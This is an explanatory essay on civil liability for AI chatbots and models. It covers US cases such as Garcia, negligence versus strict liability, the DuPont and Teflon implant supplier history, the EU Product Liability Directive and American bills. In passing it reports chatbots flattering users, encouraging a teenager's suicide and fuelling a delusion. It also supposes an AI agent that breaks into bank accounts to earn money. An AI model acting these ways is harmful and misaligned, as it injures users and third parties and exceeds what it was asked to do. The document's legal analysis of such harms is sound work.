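Courts have not settled how to classify a chatbot, and the answer affects what an injured person has to prove.

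| Classification | What the injured person must usually show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Product | A defective design or inadequate warning caused the harm | Courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products |
| Service | The provider failed to take reasonable care | She needs evidence of what the provider did wrong |
| Protected speech | The claim is one that the First Amendment allows | Claims about what the chatbot said may fail |

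One chatbot could fall into all three rows. Conway noted that courts had already disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. In 2023 a California judge found Facebook more like a service than a product, while a federal court allowed product claims about particular features of several platforms. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes *Garcia* as extending the federal court's approach to chatbots.

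The distinction between design and content works better for social media than for chatbots. On Facebook, users write the posts and the company designs the feed, whereas OpenAI trains the model that writes ChatGPT's answers. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025, the flattery was part of each answer's content but came from choices about training. A lawyer can therefore redescribe almost any harmful answer as a design defect. In the clinic's case, the patient on warfarin would complain that the developer had released a model without a filter for drug interactions, rather than that the chatbot had told her she could take ibuprofen.

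This is a reason for courts to be careful, but not to dismiss every such claim. Some defects, such as the lack of an age check, exist whatever the chatbot says. Others appear as a pattern across thousands of conversations. A single bad answer is much weaker evidence of a defective design. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, criticized Conway's ruling, suggesting that the tragic facts and the novelty of the technology had "flummoxed" her.

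The defendants in *Garcia* also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim, because users have a right to receive what the chatbot says. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights. But she said it had compared its characters to video game characters without explaining why words assembled by a language model express anyone's ideas. She cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had questioned whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to AI. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage. Futurism reported that Character.AI stressed that she had not yet ruled on all its arguments.

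A later court could still decide that the output is speech. Developers choose a model's views and tone to some extent, and people use chatbots to learn about politics and religion. It would be worrying if a state could punish a developer for an answer the state disliked. But even if a court ruled that the output is speech, a claim about a missing age check might survive, since it does not depend on what the chatbot says.

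### The case for negligence

A negligence claim avoids much of this debate, because the injured person does not have to show that a chatbot is a product. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that courts should mainly use negligence for the general-purpose models that power chatbots and AI agents, because product liability covers too few situations. Product liability does not easily apply if thieves steal a model's weights from a careless developer, or if a model causes harm while the developer is still using it internally.

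Ramakrishnan's other main argument is that negligence takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer. Suppose a chatbot comforts many people in distress but harms a few despite every reasonable precaution. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm but does not receive most of the benefit, so it may make the chatbot end any conversation that mentions suicide. Under negligence, it can let these conversations continue without being liable if its safeguards are reasonable.

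A serious weakness of negligence is that the injured person has to prove what the developer did wrong. The developer holds the training records and test results, and even its own engineers may not know why a model gave a certain answer. Ramakrishnan proposes borrowing the malfunction doctrine from product liability. Under this doctrine, if the steering of a nearly new car locks on a straight road, a jury may infer that the car was defective even though nobody can identify the faulty part.

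In the AI version, a jury could infer from the model's behaviour that the developer was careless, but only if the model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of the safety that people can legitimately expect. If someone asked an AI agent to earn money and it broke into bank accounts, the victims could take their case to a jury without first finding the mistake in training. The jury would not have to rule for them, and the developer could answer with evidence of its precautions.

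Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries, again where the model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Negligence law now mostly protects people from physical injury and property damage. The change could help someone whom a chatbot drove into a delusion but who was not physically hurt.

Courts already borrow from criminal law to a limited extent. Under negligence per se, breaking a statute meant to prevent a certain kind of harm can count as carelessness. Garcia relied on a Florida law against sexual exploitation of children online, and Conway let that claim proceed. Four of the eight cases covered by the ChatGPT motion include negligence per se claims, according to the Volokh Conspiracy.

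The malfunction rule would help the Raines more than the patient on warfarin. Most people would think a chatbot had clearly failed if it encouraged a teenager to die, but they know chatbots sometimes get facts wrong, and the developer will have warned them of this. The inference is also weaker if two companies shaped the answer, as in the clinic's case, because the bad answer alone does not show which of them was careless, if either was.

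Ramakrishnan acknowledges that most legal scholars who have written about AI liability prefer other rules. Gabriel Weil, for example, argues in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* for strict liability and punitive damages for advanced AI. The strongest reason for that view is that nobody yet knows how to make these models reliably safe. A developer could follow the best available practice, release a dangerous model and owe nothing under negligence, because no known precaution would have prevented the harm. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to look for a new precaution or delay the release.

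American courts can impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town, though van der Merwe and colleagues say courts are reluctant to add to the list. Courts also usually stop applying it to a manufacturer once a dangerous object leaves the manufacturer's possession. That limit would give developers another reason to publish their weights.

Ramakrishnan accepts that any form of liability can discourage companies from investigating their own models. In *Garcia*, for example, the plaintiff's lawyers used Google employees' research on the dangers of LaMDA as evidence that Google knew enough to be culpable. A company that had done no research would have been harder to accuse of aiding and abetting. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulators or independent experts to check that developers look for dangers before release, when there is not yet an injury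 to sue over.

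## Medical implants: what happened when material suppliers were sued

Making developers pay for more of the harm their models cause could lead them to build safer models, but it could also lead them to stop selling to customers whose products might hurt someone. The best historical evidence for the second possibility comes from medical implants. Around 1990, patients began suing the chemical company DuPont over jaw implants that another firm had designed. DuPont won every case that went to trial. But it and other suppliers then stopped selling materials to many implant makers, including makers of devices that had nothing to do with the lawsuits.

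### Teflon in a jaw implant

Charles Homsy, a DuPont employee, wanted to make implants from Teflon, the plastic used on non-stick pans. DuPont declined to take part, and he left in 1966 to work in Houston. The next year, the hospital where he did his research tried to buy Teflon. DuPont replied that it did not make the material for medical use and had not done the necessary long-term studies. It also cited reports that pure Teflon implants tended to break up in load-bearing joints. DuPont agreed to sell only after the hospital signed a disclaimer. Homsy called DuPont's account of the research "crucially incomplete" and said that later work had solved the problem.

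In 1969 he founded a small company, Vitek, whose implant replaced part of the joint between the jaw and the skull. A layer of Teflon film protected the rest of the implant from wear. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the implant's sale in 1983. By the late 1980s, the film was breaking into particles, and patients were in pain as the implants wore away the surrounding bone. DuPont stopped supplying Vitek in November 1989, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy the following June.

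Patients then sued DuPont, which could afford to pay them. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that 1,605 patients and spouses brought 651 lawsuits, and that the litigation lasted ten years and cost DuPont more than $40 million. The House Judiciary Committee's report on a bill to protect suppliers, *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (1998), puts the cost at "several million dollars". Even the lower figure is far more than DuPont earned from the implants. Each implant sold for at least $50 but contained about five cents' worth of Teflon, so DuPont would have had to supply Teflon for 800 million implants to take in $40 million.

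### The component supplier rule

DuPont's lawyers relied on the rule that Garcia's lawyers later used against Google. Under this rule, a supplier is liable if its component is defective, or if it takes a substantial part in building the component into a product and this makes the product defective. Otherwise, the company that makes the finished product is responsible for choosing suitable parts. In *Klem v. E.I. DuPont De Nemours Co*, Higginbotham (1994) ruled for DuPont under Louisiana law. DuPont had warned Vitek, owned no part of it and had no control over the design, testing or manufacture of the implants.

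Two years later, another federal appeals court upheld DuPont's victory in about 280 consolidated cases. The patients argued that the film was defective for a foreseeable use. Bowman (1996), in *In re TMJ Implants Products Liability Litigation*, answered that the film was safe for many other purposes, such as insulating pipes, and that a different design would have made it a different material. The court reasoned that Vitek had chosen the wrong material for a jaw. It held that foreseeability did not matter, because a supplier would otherwise need an expert in every customer's line of business.

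Judge Heaney dissented. He agreed that suppliers should not have to research every possible use of their products, but there was evidence that DuPont already knew what Vitek was making and that Teflon could disintegrate in such an implant whatever its design. He would have let a jury decide whether DuPont should have refused to sell, or at least given Vitek adequate warnings.

His argument about knowledge is strong, but his argument about warnings is weaker because DuPont had told Homsy about the danger and Homsy thought he had overcome it. The majority's rule was still hard on patients. Thompson Coe's *Component Suppliers* notes that courts applied it even though the implant maker was insolvent. Patients with a good claim against the maker therefore could not collect, and they had no claim against the supplier, which could pay.

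### How suppliers withdrew

For about 30 years, large chemical companies had sold materials to implant makers while disclaiming responsibility for medical uses. The lawsuits persuaded many of them that this had become too risky. Patients were also suing silicone suppliers over breast implants. In 1992, Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants, which are those that stay in the body for more than 30 days.

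In January 1993, DuPont told its customers it would phase out sales of materials for permanent implants within about a year. In the letter, which Galasso and Luo reproduce in an appendix, DuPont blamed the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of dealing with implant makers. Makers of temporary implants could still buy from DuPont, but only under a contract with special terms on risk.

In an industry survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly for fear of lawsuits. Many of those that stayed demanded strong indemnities and proof that the customer had the insurance or assets to honour them. Suppliers lost very little money by leaving the implant market. By one estimate, the implant market for polymers, the family of plastics that includes Teflon, was worth 0.005 per cent of what suppliers earned from other industries.

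Much of this evidence comes from a trade association that wanted Congress to protect suppliers. Five Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee saw "no evidence of a shortage". They pointed out that a 1997 register still listed several manufacturers for almost every implant supposedly at risk. That is a fair reply to claims that existing devices were about to disappear, but one cannot tell from a register how many new devices companies never developed.

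### The effect on new implants

Galasso and Luo tried to measure that loss using patents. They took 46,645 American medical device patents applied for between 1985 and 1995 and sorted the patent office's narrow technical categories into implants and other devices. They left out jaw and breast implants because problems with those products could have reduced innovation directly.

Before 1990, the average implant category had 0.52 fewer applications a year than the average category of other devices. After that, the other categories averaged 2.06 a year. If the gap had stayed the same, implant categories would have averaged 1.54, but they averaged about 0.98, which is 0.56 (36 per cent) lower.

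A fall in implant patenting after 1990 could have had other causes, such as patients becoming afraid of implants or makers fearing lawsuits against themselves. Galasso and Luo therefore compared American firms with foreign ones. Both faced American liability law when they sold in the United States, but foreign firms could more easily buy materials from suppliers elsewhere. Implant patenting by American firms fell significantly compared with that of foreign firms. Hospital data showed no significant drop in implant operations compared with other procedures.

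The timing only partly supports the supply explanation. The fall grew as more suppliers withdrew, but it began in 1990, two years before Dow Chemical left the market and three before DuPont announced its new policy. Something else probably caused the first part of the fall. Some firms may have expected a shortage or worried about being sued themselves.

The suppliers facing lawsuits kept innovating much as before, but their customers invented less. Galasso and Luo found no significant decline in patents for the affected polymers, even at DuPont, because demand from other industries still made the research worthwhile.

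The study does not show whether patients were better or worse off. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices would have provided at least $4.1 billion a year in benefits, but they call the figure illustrative and do not fully account for injuries avoided. Some of the missing implants might have failed as Vitek's did. Vitek's implant material was patented, so it would have counted as progress in a tally of patents.

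### What the 1998 Act changed

Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act in August 1998. It protects suppliers of raw materials and components for implants unless they also make or sell the implant, or supply something that does not meet the contract or agreed specifications. It does not cover claims about silicone gel breast implants.

Courts in most states already followed rules similar to the Act's, and the House Judiciary Committee had found no final judgment holding a supplier liable. The Act mainly made it less expensive for suppliers to win. A supplier can ask for dismissal at the start of a case, and the court generally decides on written statements. The Act strictly limits the documents and testimony that the patient can demand. If evidence at the trial against the implant maker suggests that the supplier's negligence caused the injury, the court can bring the supplier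 back into the case after the trial.

The Democrats who opposed the bill objected that it would protect even a supplier that knew its material would injure people. They thought the chance to bring a supplier back into the lawsuit would help patients little, because a patient would have to try the case twice and might never see the evidence needed to bring the supplier back.

Implant patenting returned to its earlier level relative to other devices within four or five years of the Act. The Act may have helped, but Galasso and Luo note that implant makers had also found other materials and suppliers, and had given suppliers stronger indemnities. By 2016 suppliers had invoked the Act in five court cases and won them all.

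### How far a model resembles Teflon

A general-purpose model is a component much like Teflon, because its developer sells it to many industries and may know little about any one customer's product. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), an article in the Journal of Tort Law, uses the law on component suppliers to work out when companies in an AI supply chain should be liable. It proposes that courts consider each company's expertise, the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient, the setting in which the system operates, whether the supplier should have foreseen the use and its risks, and how much each company contributed to the harm.

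In the clinic's case, these factors support different conclusions. The developer is best placed to add a filter for drug interactions, but only the clinic can have a nurse check the answers.

The article disagrees with Bowman about foreseeability. His reason for ignoring it is less persuasive for AI models, because a developer can test its model on common drug questions without knowing anything about a particular clinic. His reason still applies to unusual uses. For example, a developer should not need an expert on lift maintenance in case a repair firm asks its model to interpret a vibration reading.

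| | DuPont and Vitek | Developer and clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Who produced the part that failed? | DuPont made the film; Vitek put it in a jaw | The model writes the answer; the clinic's prompt influences it |
| Could the supplier change it after the sale? | No | Yes, if the developer hosts the model and can update it |
| Could the supplier make it safer for this use? | Only by making a different material | Often, by retraining it or adding a filter |
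| How much of the product's price went to the supplier? | About 0.1 per cent or less | Varies, but it could be much more |
| What did the supplier warn about? | Teflon breaking up in load-bearing joints | Usually errors in general |

The first branch of the rule concerns whether the component is defective. One way to test this is to run the patient's question through the model without the clinic's prompt. If the answer is still that someone on warfarin can take ibuprofen, the fault is at least partly in the model. The developer could reply, as DuPont did, that it never designed the product for medical use. But the developer could correct how the model handles drug interactions and still have a general-purpose model, while DuPont could not have changed how Teflon behaved without making it a different material.

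If the warning disappeared only when the developer's update was combined with the clinic's prompt, the model might pass that test. The patient would then have to show, under the second branch, that the developer substantially took part in the integration. Running the model on its own servers may not be enough, since a company that only rents out computers also helps to produce every answer. The update is better evidence, because with it the developer replaced the version the clinic had tested inside a working product. DuPont would have been in a similar position if it could have altered the film in patients' jaws after surgery.

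Bowman said that a supplier should not have to insure against accidents "after that component part leaves the supplier's hands", but a model running on the developer's servers has not left the developer's hands. The argument for protecting the developer is stronger if the clinic chose a fixed version of the model, and stronger still if the clinic downloaded the weights. The argument is weaker if the developer's engineers adapted the model for the clinic, because Bowman noted that suppliers can be liable for parts they design specially for a particular use or when they have some control over the final design. Garcia's claim against Google might have clarified how much involvement is enough to make a supplier liable, but it settled before trial.

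Copying the 1998 Act for AI would also make it harder for patients to get evidence. Records of which model version answered a patient, and of what the developer knew about its faults, may exist only on the developer's systems. If a court dismissed the developer from the case before the patient could demand those records, she might never learn whether the developer had caused the error.

### Would developers refuse medical customers?

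Galasso and Luo explain the suppliers' withdrawal with a simple model. Suppose the most that each implant maker would pay for the material in one implant is spread evenly between $0 and $1, and the material costs the supplier nothing to produce. The supplier earns the most by charging 50 cents, and half the makers buy.

If each sale also brings an expected 40 cents in legal costs, the best price rises to 70 cents and only 30 per cent of makers buy. Once expected legal costs reach $1, the supplier cannot make money at any price a maker would pay, so it leaves and relies on its other markets. Legal costs include the cost of defending cases the supplier wins, so winning in court is not enough to keep it in the market.

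The same calculation could apply to a developer that earns a few thousand dollars a year from a clinic but could face a lawsuit costing millions. Galasso and Luo expect the problem to be worst where harms are hard to predict and many customers are small firms that would go bankrupt if they had to pay damages. They name AI as a natural setting for this problem, but they have no data on AI companies.

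AI developers may react less strongly than the material suppliers did. Medicine was a negligible market for DuPont, but OpenAI has a healthcare version of ChatGPT, which suggests that it expects worthwhile revenue from medicine. A clinic can also switch to another model or download one, though it would have to test the replacement. Implant makers sometimes had no other supplier, and finding a suitable substitute could be extremely expensive.

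Developers might also withdraw less openly, by demanding the kind of indemnities and proof of insurance that many of the remaining material suppliers demanded. A large hospital group could probably provide both, but a start-up building a chatbot for people with a rare disease might not be able to. In Galasso and Luo's data, implant patenting fell less among the six largest patent holders than among other firms.

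A developer could also forbid medical uses in its usage policy without checking whether clinics obey. When DuPont stopped shipping film, implant makers could no longer get it from DuPont, but a clinic that ignored a usage policy would still have a working chatbot, and its patients would face the same risk as before. The developer would keep collecting fees and could argue that the clinic was to blame. A court should therefore give more weight to a ban the developer enforces than to one that exists only in the contract.

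The evidence from implants is also unusual. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier studies, one of them their own, that found greater liability was on average associated with more research or more patents. One reason is that liability rewards companies for inventing safer products.

In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) later studied what happens when patients sue device makers themselves. They followed 45 leading firms from 1995 to 2020. Major litigation lasted about seven years on average, and during it a firm was about 40 per cent less likely to apply to the FDA to sell a new device in the affected category. That is a serious delay for patients waiting for better devices. But applications recovered shortly after the litigation ended, the fall did not spread to other categories, and patenting did not slow. Devices introduced during and after the litigation were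 also safer, judging partly by reports of deaths and injuries.

A developer that hosts and updates its model is more like those device makers than like DuPont, because it can respond to a lawsuit by fixing the product, whereas DuPont could do little except stop selling.

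## The EU Product Liability Directive and American bills

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a software maker that can still update its product can be liable for a defect that appears after the sale. The directive replaces a 1985 law and covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. American lawmakers have passed or proposed narrower measures, some of which let a developer limit its liability by defining what its product is for.

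### Software as a product

A company that makes a defective product is liable under the directive even if it was careful. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges consider, among other things, how people will foreseeably use the product, which includes some careless use. A plausible example is a driver who looks away because the car is steering itself. A company cannot make a dangerous product safe just by adding warnings.

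Under the directive, software counts as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. American judges still disagree about whether software is a product. The directive's preamble states, however, that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim under the 1985 law by a newspaper reader who had followed a printed tip to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, which should have read two to five minutes. The court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

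A developer could argue that a chatbot's wrong answer about ibuprofen is just bad advice. The patient could call it a design defect, as she might in America. Her argument fits the new directive better, because the directive expressly covers AI systems, many of which produce only text. No court has yet decided the question under the new directive.

### The control test

Under the 1985 law, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. The new directive keeps this defence but withholds it if the defect results from any of the following within the manufacturer's control:

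- a related service, which is a digital service that the product needs in order to perform one of its functions
- software, including updates
- a lack of updates necessary to keep the product safe
- a substantial modification of the product

A manufacturer has control if it changes the product, or authorises or consents to someone else changing it. Having "the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", directly or through another company, is also enough.

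For a hosted model, this means that a developer's power over the model counts even when unused. A developer can also be liable for failing to supply a safety update, so it gains nothing by leaving a known danger alone. Supplying a fix doesn't by itself show that the earlier version was defective, because a court may not find a product defective solely because a better version exists. This should ease a worry that English lawyers have discussed, that a company looks better in court if it never fixes anything.

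The directive is less clear about which missing updates can lead to liability. Its binding text covers any update necessary to maintain safety. The preamble, which helps courts interpret that text, focuses on security updates against hackers and says the directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates. A court might therefore limit the rule to missing security updates. Even then, a patient hurt by a model that had always been bad at drug interactions could argue that it was defective from the start.

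A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that, while it controlled the product, scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence will probably help AI developers less than they might hope, because it covers only defects that could not be discovered. Developers often cannot stop a model from inventing facts, but they can discover that it does so.

Publishing a model's weights only sometimes frees the developer from liability under the directive. The directive exempts free and open-source software if its maker develops or supplies it outside any commercial activity. Meta would struggle to show this for Llama, and Llama's usage restrictions make it doubtful that the model is "free and open-source". If a company builds an exempt model into a commercial product, that company alone is liable for the model's defects. The directive covers a developer that publishes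 weights commercially, but the preamble excuses a manufacturer whose customer fails to install a security update.

### When an update makes the clinic's chatbot dangerous

Suppose the clinic is in Lithuania, which has adopted the directive, and launches its chatbot in January 2027. It has written its own software around a model it rents from a developer. In March the developer's update shortens the chatbot's replies, the warning about bleeding disappears, and the patient on warfarin ends up in hospital.

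The clinic is probably a manufacturer. The definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use or puts their name on one, and it applies even though patients use the chatbot for free. The rented model is a component, meaning any item, physical or not, that someone integrates into a product or connects to it. The model also fits the definition of a related service, because the chatbot cannot answer without it. This should not change the result, since the directive treats a related service as a type of component.

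The patient can sue either company or both. The clinic is liable for a defective component that it chose to build in, even if the defect came from a developer's update that the clinic did not know about. It cannot defend itself by arguing that the chatbot was safe in January, because it consented to the developer's updates when it accepted the contract.

The developer is liable if its model was defective and made the chatbot defective. It cannot rely on the model's condition in January either, since it supplied the update. Its best defence is that the defect came from the design of the clinic's product, specifically the prompt that asked for brief, reassuring answers. If the updated model leaves out the warning even without that prompt, this defence should fail. If the warning disappears only when the update and the prompt combine, the outcome is hard to predict, because the directive has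 no rule on how much of the defect must come from the clinic's design.

Once the patient has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant records, such as the developer's test results for the update and the log of which version answered her. Judges must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets. If a company refuses to comply, the court presumes that its product was defective.

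The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. She does not need to explain how the model works. The companies can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

If both companies are liable, she can collect the whole sum from either. A court may reduce the award if she was partly at fault, for instance by ignoring a prominent instruction to check with a pharmacist. It cannot reduce one company's liability to her on the ground that someone else also contributed to the harm.

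If the clinic had instead bought a finished chatbot from a start-up, the start-up would be the manufacturer. The clinic would probably not be liable under the directive, which covers those who make and supply products but not businesses that merely use them. The patient could still sue the clinic for negligence under national law.

### What contracts can still do

Under the directive, no contract can limit or exclude a company's liability to the injured person. A clause that capped an injured user's damages at $100 would have no effect.

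The clinic has less protection. If it pays the patient, it may pursue the developer under national law, but the directive does not expressly stop the developer from capping that claim at a year's fees or demanding an indemnity. The clinic could therefore pay nearly all the compensation for an injury that the developer's update caused.

The clinic can argue from the directive's text, which lets a manufacturer agree to waive recourse against the maker of a defective software component if that maker is a very small or small business. In EU law, that means fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. An exception for small firms suggests that large ones cannot have the same waiver. A large developer would answer that the directive leaves recourse to national law, and that the exception only guarantees small firms what larger ones may still negotiate. Until a court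 decides, large developers have good reason to keep the cap in their European contracts.

### Losses and products outside the directive

Under the Directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of private data. Financial loss alone, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not qualify. Several people and businesses harmed by AI in other countries, or whose cases fall under other laws, would therefore have no claim under the Directive.

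| Claimant | Main loss | Could the directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dillon Angulo, injured in the Tesla crash | Physical injury | Yes |
| Adam Raine's parents | Their son's death | Yes, if ChatGPT was defective and caused it |
| Jake Moffatt, misled by Air Canada's chatbot | Money | No |
| Derek Mobley, rejected through Workday | Discrimination | No |
| The Munich publisher in Google's AI summary | Business reputation | No |

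The injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but an ordinary update does not.

The 1985 law continues to apply to chatbots already on sale unless a substantial modification turns them into new products. If product safety rules set no threshold, a change is substantial only if it raises or alters the risk and the maker did not foresee it in its first risk assessment. A developer that planned for regular updates could try to keep an old chatbot under the 1985 law, but any new product it launched would come under the new directive.

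### Which countries have adopted it

All 27 member states must adopt the directive by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in August that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had draft laws, and Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken early steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

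As with the Platform Work Directive, an injured person in a country that is late in writing the directive into national law cannot enforce it directly against a private company. The national court must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but it cannot rewrite that law.

The rules are meant to be nearly identical everywhere, but some differences have already appeared. The directive lets countries bar manufacturers from arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect, and Finland will do so. Finland and Sweden have also proposed easier conditions for presuming a defect, though Reed Smith doubts whether the directive permits this. The patient's chances could therefore depend partly on where she lives.

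### The AI Act and the withdrawn liability directive

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is mainly meant to prevent harm. Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market. Providers of general-purpose models must give businesses that build on them enough documentation to understand what the models can and cannot do.

The EU AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must supply instructions for deployers to follow. Deployers must also put competent people in charge of oversight, keep the logs they control and report serious incidents. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

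A deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A contract can divide the duties differently when the deployer has only put its name on the system. A clinic that writes its own software around a rented model is probably a provider from the start. A clinic that turns a ready-made general chatbot into a medical adviser becomes a provider if the new use is high-risk, for example because the chatbot is now a medical device that needs outside approval.

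The company that supplied the ready-made chatbot must then cooperate with the clinic and share information, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. It can therefore avoid this duty with a sentence in its usage policy. The exemption is fair to a company that enforces the policy, but it applies even without enforcement.

Violating the AI Act can lead to fines but does not by itself entitle a patient to damages. A violation can still help her in court, because under the Product Liability Directive judges presume that a product is defective if it violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury she suffered. One example in the directive's preamble is a product that lacks legally required logging.

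In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims in which the injured person has to prove fault. It would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, to presume that a company's breach of duty had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it.

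The Product Liability Directive already gives people who are physically injured much of this help against manufacturers. The withdrawal matters more to people who want to sue a deployer or whose loss is purely financial. They must rely on national law, which may require them to prove carelessness without seeing how the system worked.

### Five American measures

No American measure is as broad as the directive. Two are already law, two are bills in Congress, and one is a company's draft.

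| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it mainly does |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Removes one defence |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Regulates automated decisions and divides liability for discrimination |
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill from September 2025 | Creates federal product liability for AI |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill from July 2026 | Requires audits and allows emergency orders |
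| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced; Anthropic is revising it | Requires evaluations and lets courts block models |

The two bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress passes them first. Their sponsors could then reintroduce them.

### California removes one excuse

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) became law in October 2025. The Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). Under the law, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may no longer argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

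Maggy Krell, the Assembly member behind the bill, pointed to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide (Office of Assemblymember Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). According to a California Legislature analysis, defendants can sometimes escape liability if an independent force breaks the chain between their conduct and the injury. The concern is that companies might describe their own software as such a force.

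California's AB 316, which bars developers and deployers from arguing that an AI agent acted on its own, probably changes little. Air Canada's attempt to treat its chatbot as responsible for its own words failed without such a law. Defendants in California can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame another company. A developer can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, which may amount to nearly the same defense as the one the law bars. AB 316 also applies equally to developers and deployers, so it does not help a court decide which of them should pay.

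### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate, is the American bill closest to the European approach. It would treat AI systems as products and let individuals and attorneys general sue in federal court. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or breaking an express promise. Developers would also be strictly liable for defects that made their systems unreasonably dangerous, including when people misused the systems in foreseeable ways. The bill would cover physical injury, financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress, including some harms that the EU directive excludes.

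The bill is unusually favorable to deployers. A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case on request, as long as the developer was a party and could pay.

If the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would be liable in its place and could seek an indemnity afterwards. Injured people would then be less likely to be left, as Vitek's patients were, with a valid claim only against a bankrupt firm.

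If both companies contributed to the harm, each could be "jointly and severally liable", but only for the portion that its own conduct caused. These two provisions conflict, because joint and several liability normally makes each defendant liable for the whole sum. Unless Congress fixed the drafting, courts would have to choose between them.

The bill goes further than the directive on contracts. A developer could not "unreasonably" limit its liability in a contract with a deployer, so the clinic might be able to defeat a cap of one year's fees. The bill would also void clauses that rule out "any forum or procedure", which could include clauses that require arbitration. It does not mention indemnities that a deployer gives to a developer, but a court might treat one as a disguised limit on liability. If the court enforced the indemnity, the clinic could win dismissal from the patient's lawsuit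 and still have to cover the developer's losses from it.

The bill is also less clear than the directive about updates. The claimant generally has to show that the system was defective at the time of "sale or distribution". A court could treat each update to a hosted model as a new distribution, but the bill doesn't require it to.

A use that the developer intends cannot count as misuse, and courts would infer the intended use from marketing only if the developer had not specified one. OpenAI's statement that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment could therefore help it argue that the clinic had deliberately misused the model. The EU directive instead relies on reasonably foreseeable use, which a company cannot narrow simply by rewriting its terms.

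In the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, Durbin argues that letting victims sue would force companies to design with safety in mind. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* quotes support from the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and from the Social Media Victims Law Center. Both speak for lawyers who would bring such cases, so they have an interest in the bill as well as experience of the problem.

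Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warns that the bill would cover harm that happened before it became law, which may be unfair and raise constitutional problems. The objection is strong with regard to deterrence, since a new penalty cannot change how careful a company was in the past. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as introduced at the end of August 2026.

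### Colorado divides liability by fault

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. On 14 May 2026 the state replaced it with SB 26-189, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). The new law covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people in areas such as hiring, housing, lending and health care.

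*科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarises the duties under Colorado's new AI law. Developers must tell deployers what their automated decision-making technology is for, what its known limits are and how to use it. Deployers must notify the people affected and, if a decision goes against someone, explain it within 30 days and offer a way to request human review.

In a discrimination case under state law, the developer and the deployer share liability according to their fault. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the technology as intended and the technology materially influenced the decision. If an employer used a tool built for ranking nurses to rank managers, the developer would probably owe nothing.

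This is reasonable if the developer explained the limits, as the law requires. But a developer could describe the intended uses so narrowly that few customers would stay within them. And dividing the liability achieves little if an enforceable indemnity makes the employer pay the developer's share.
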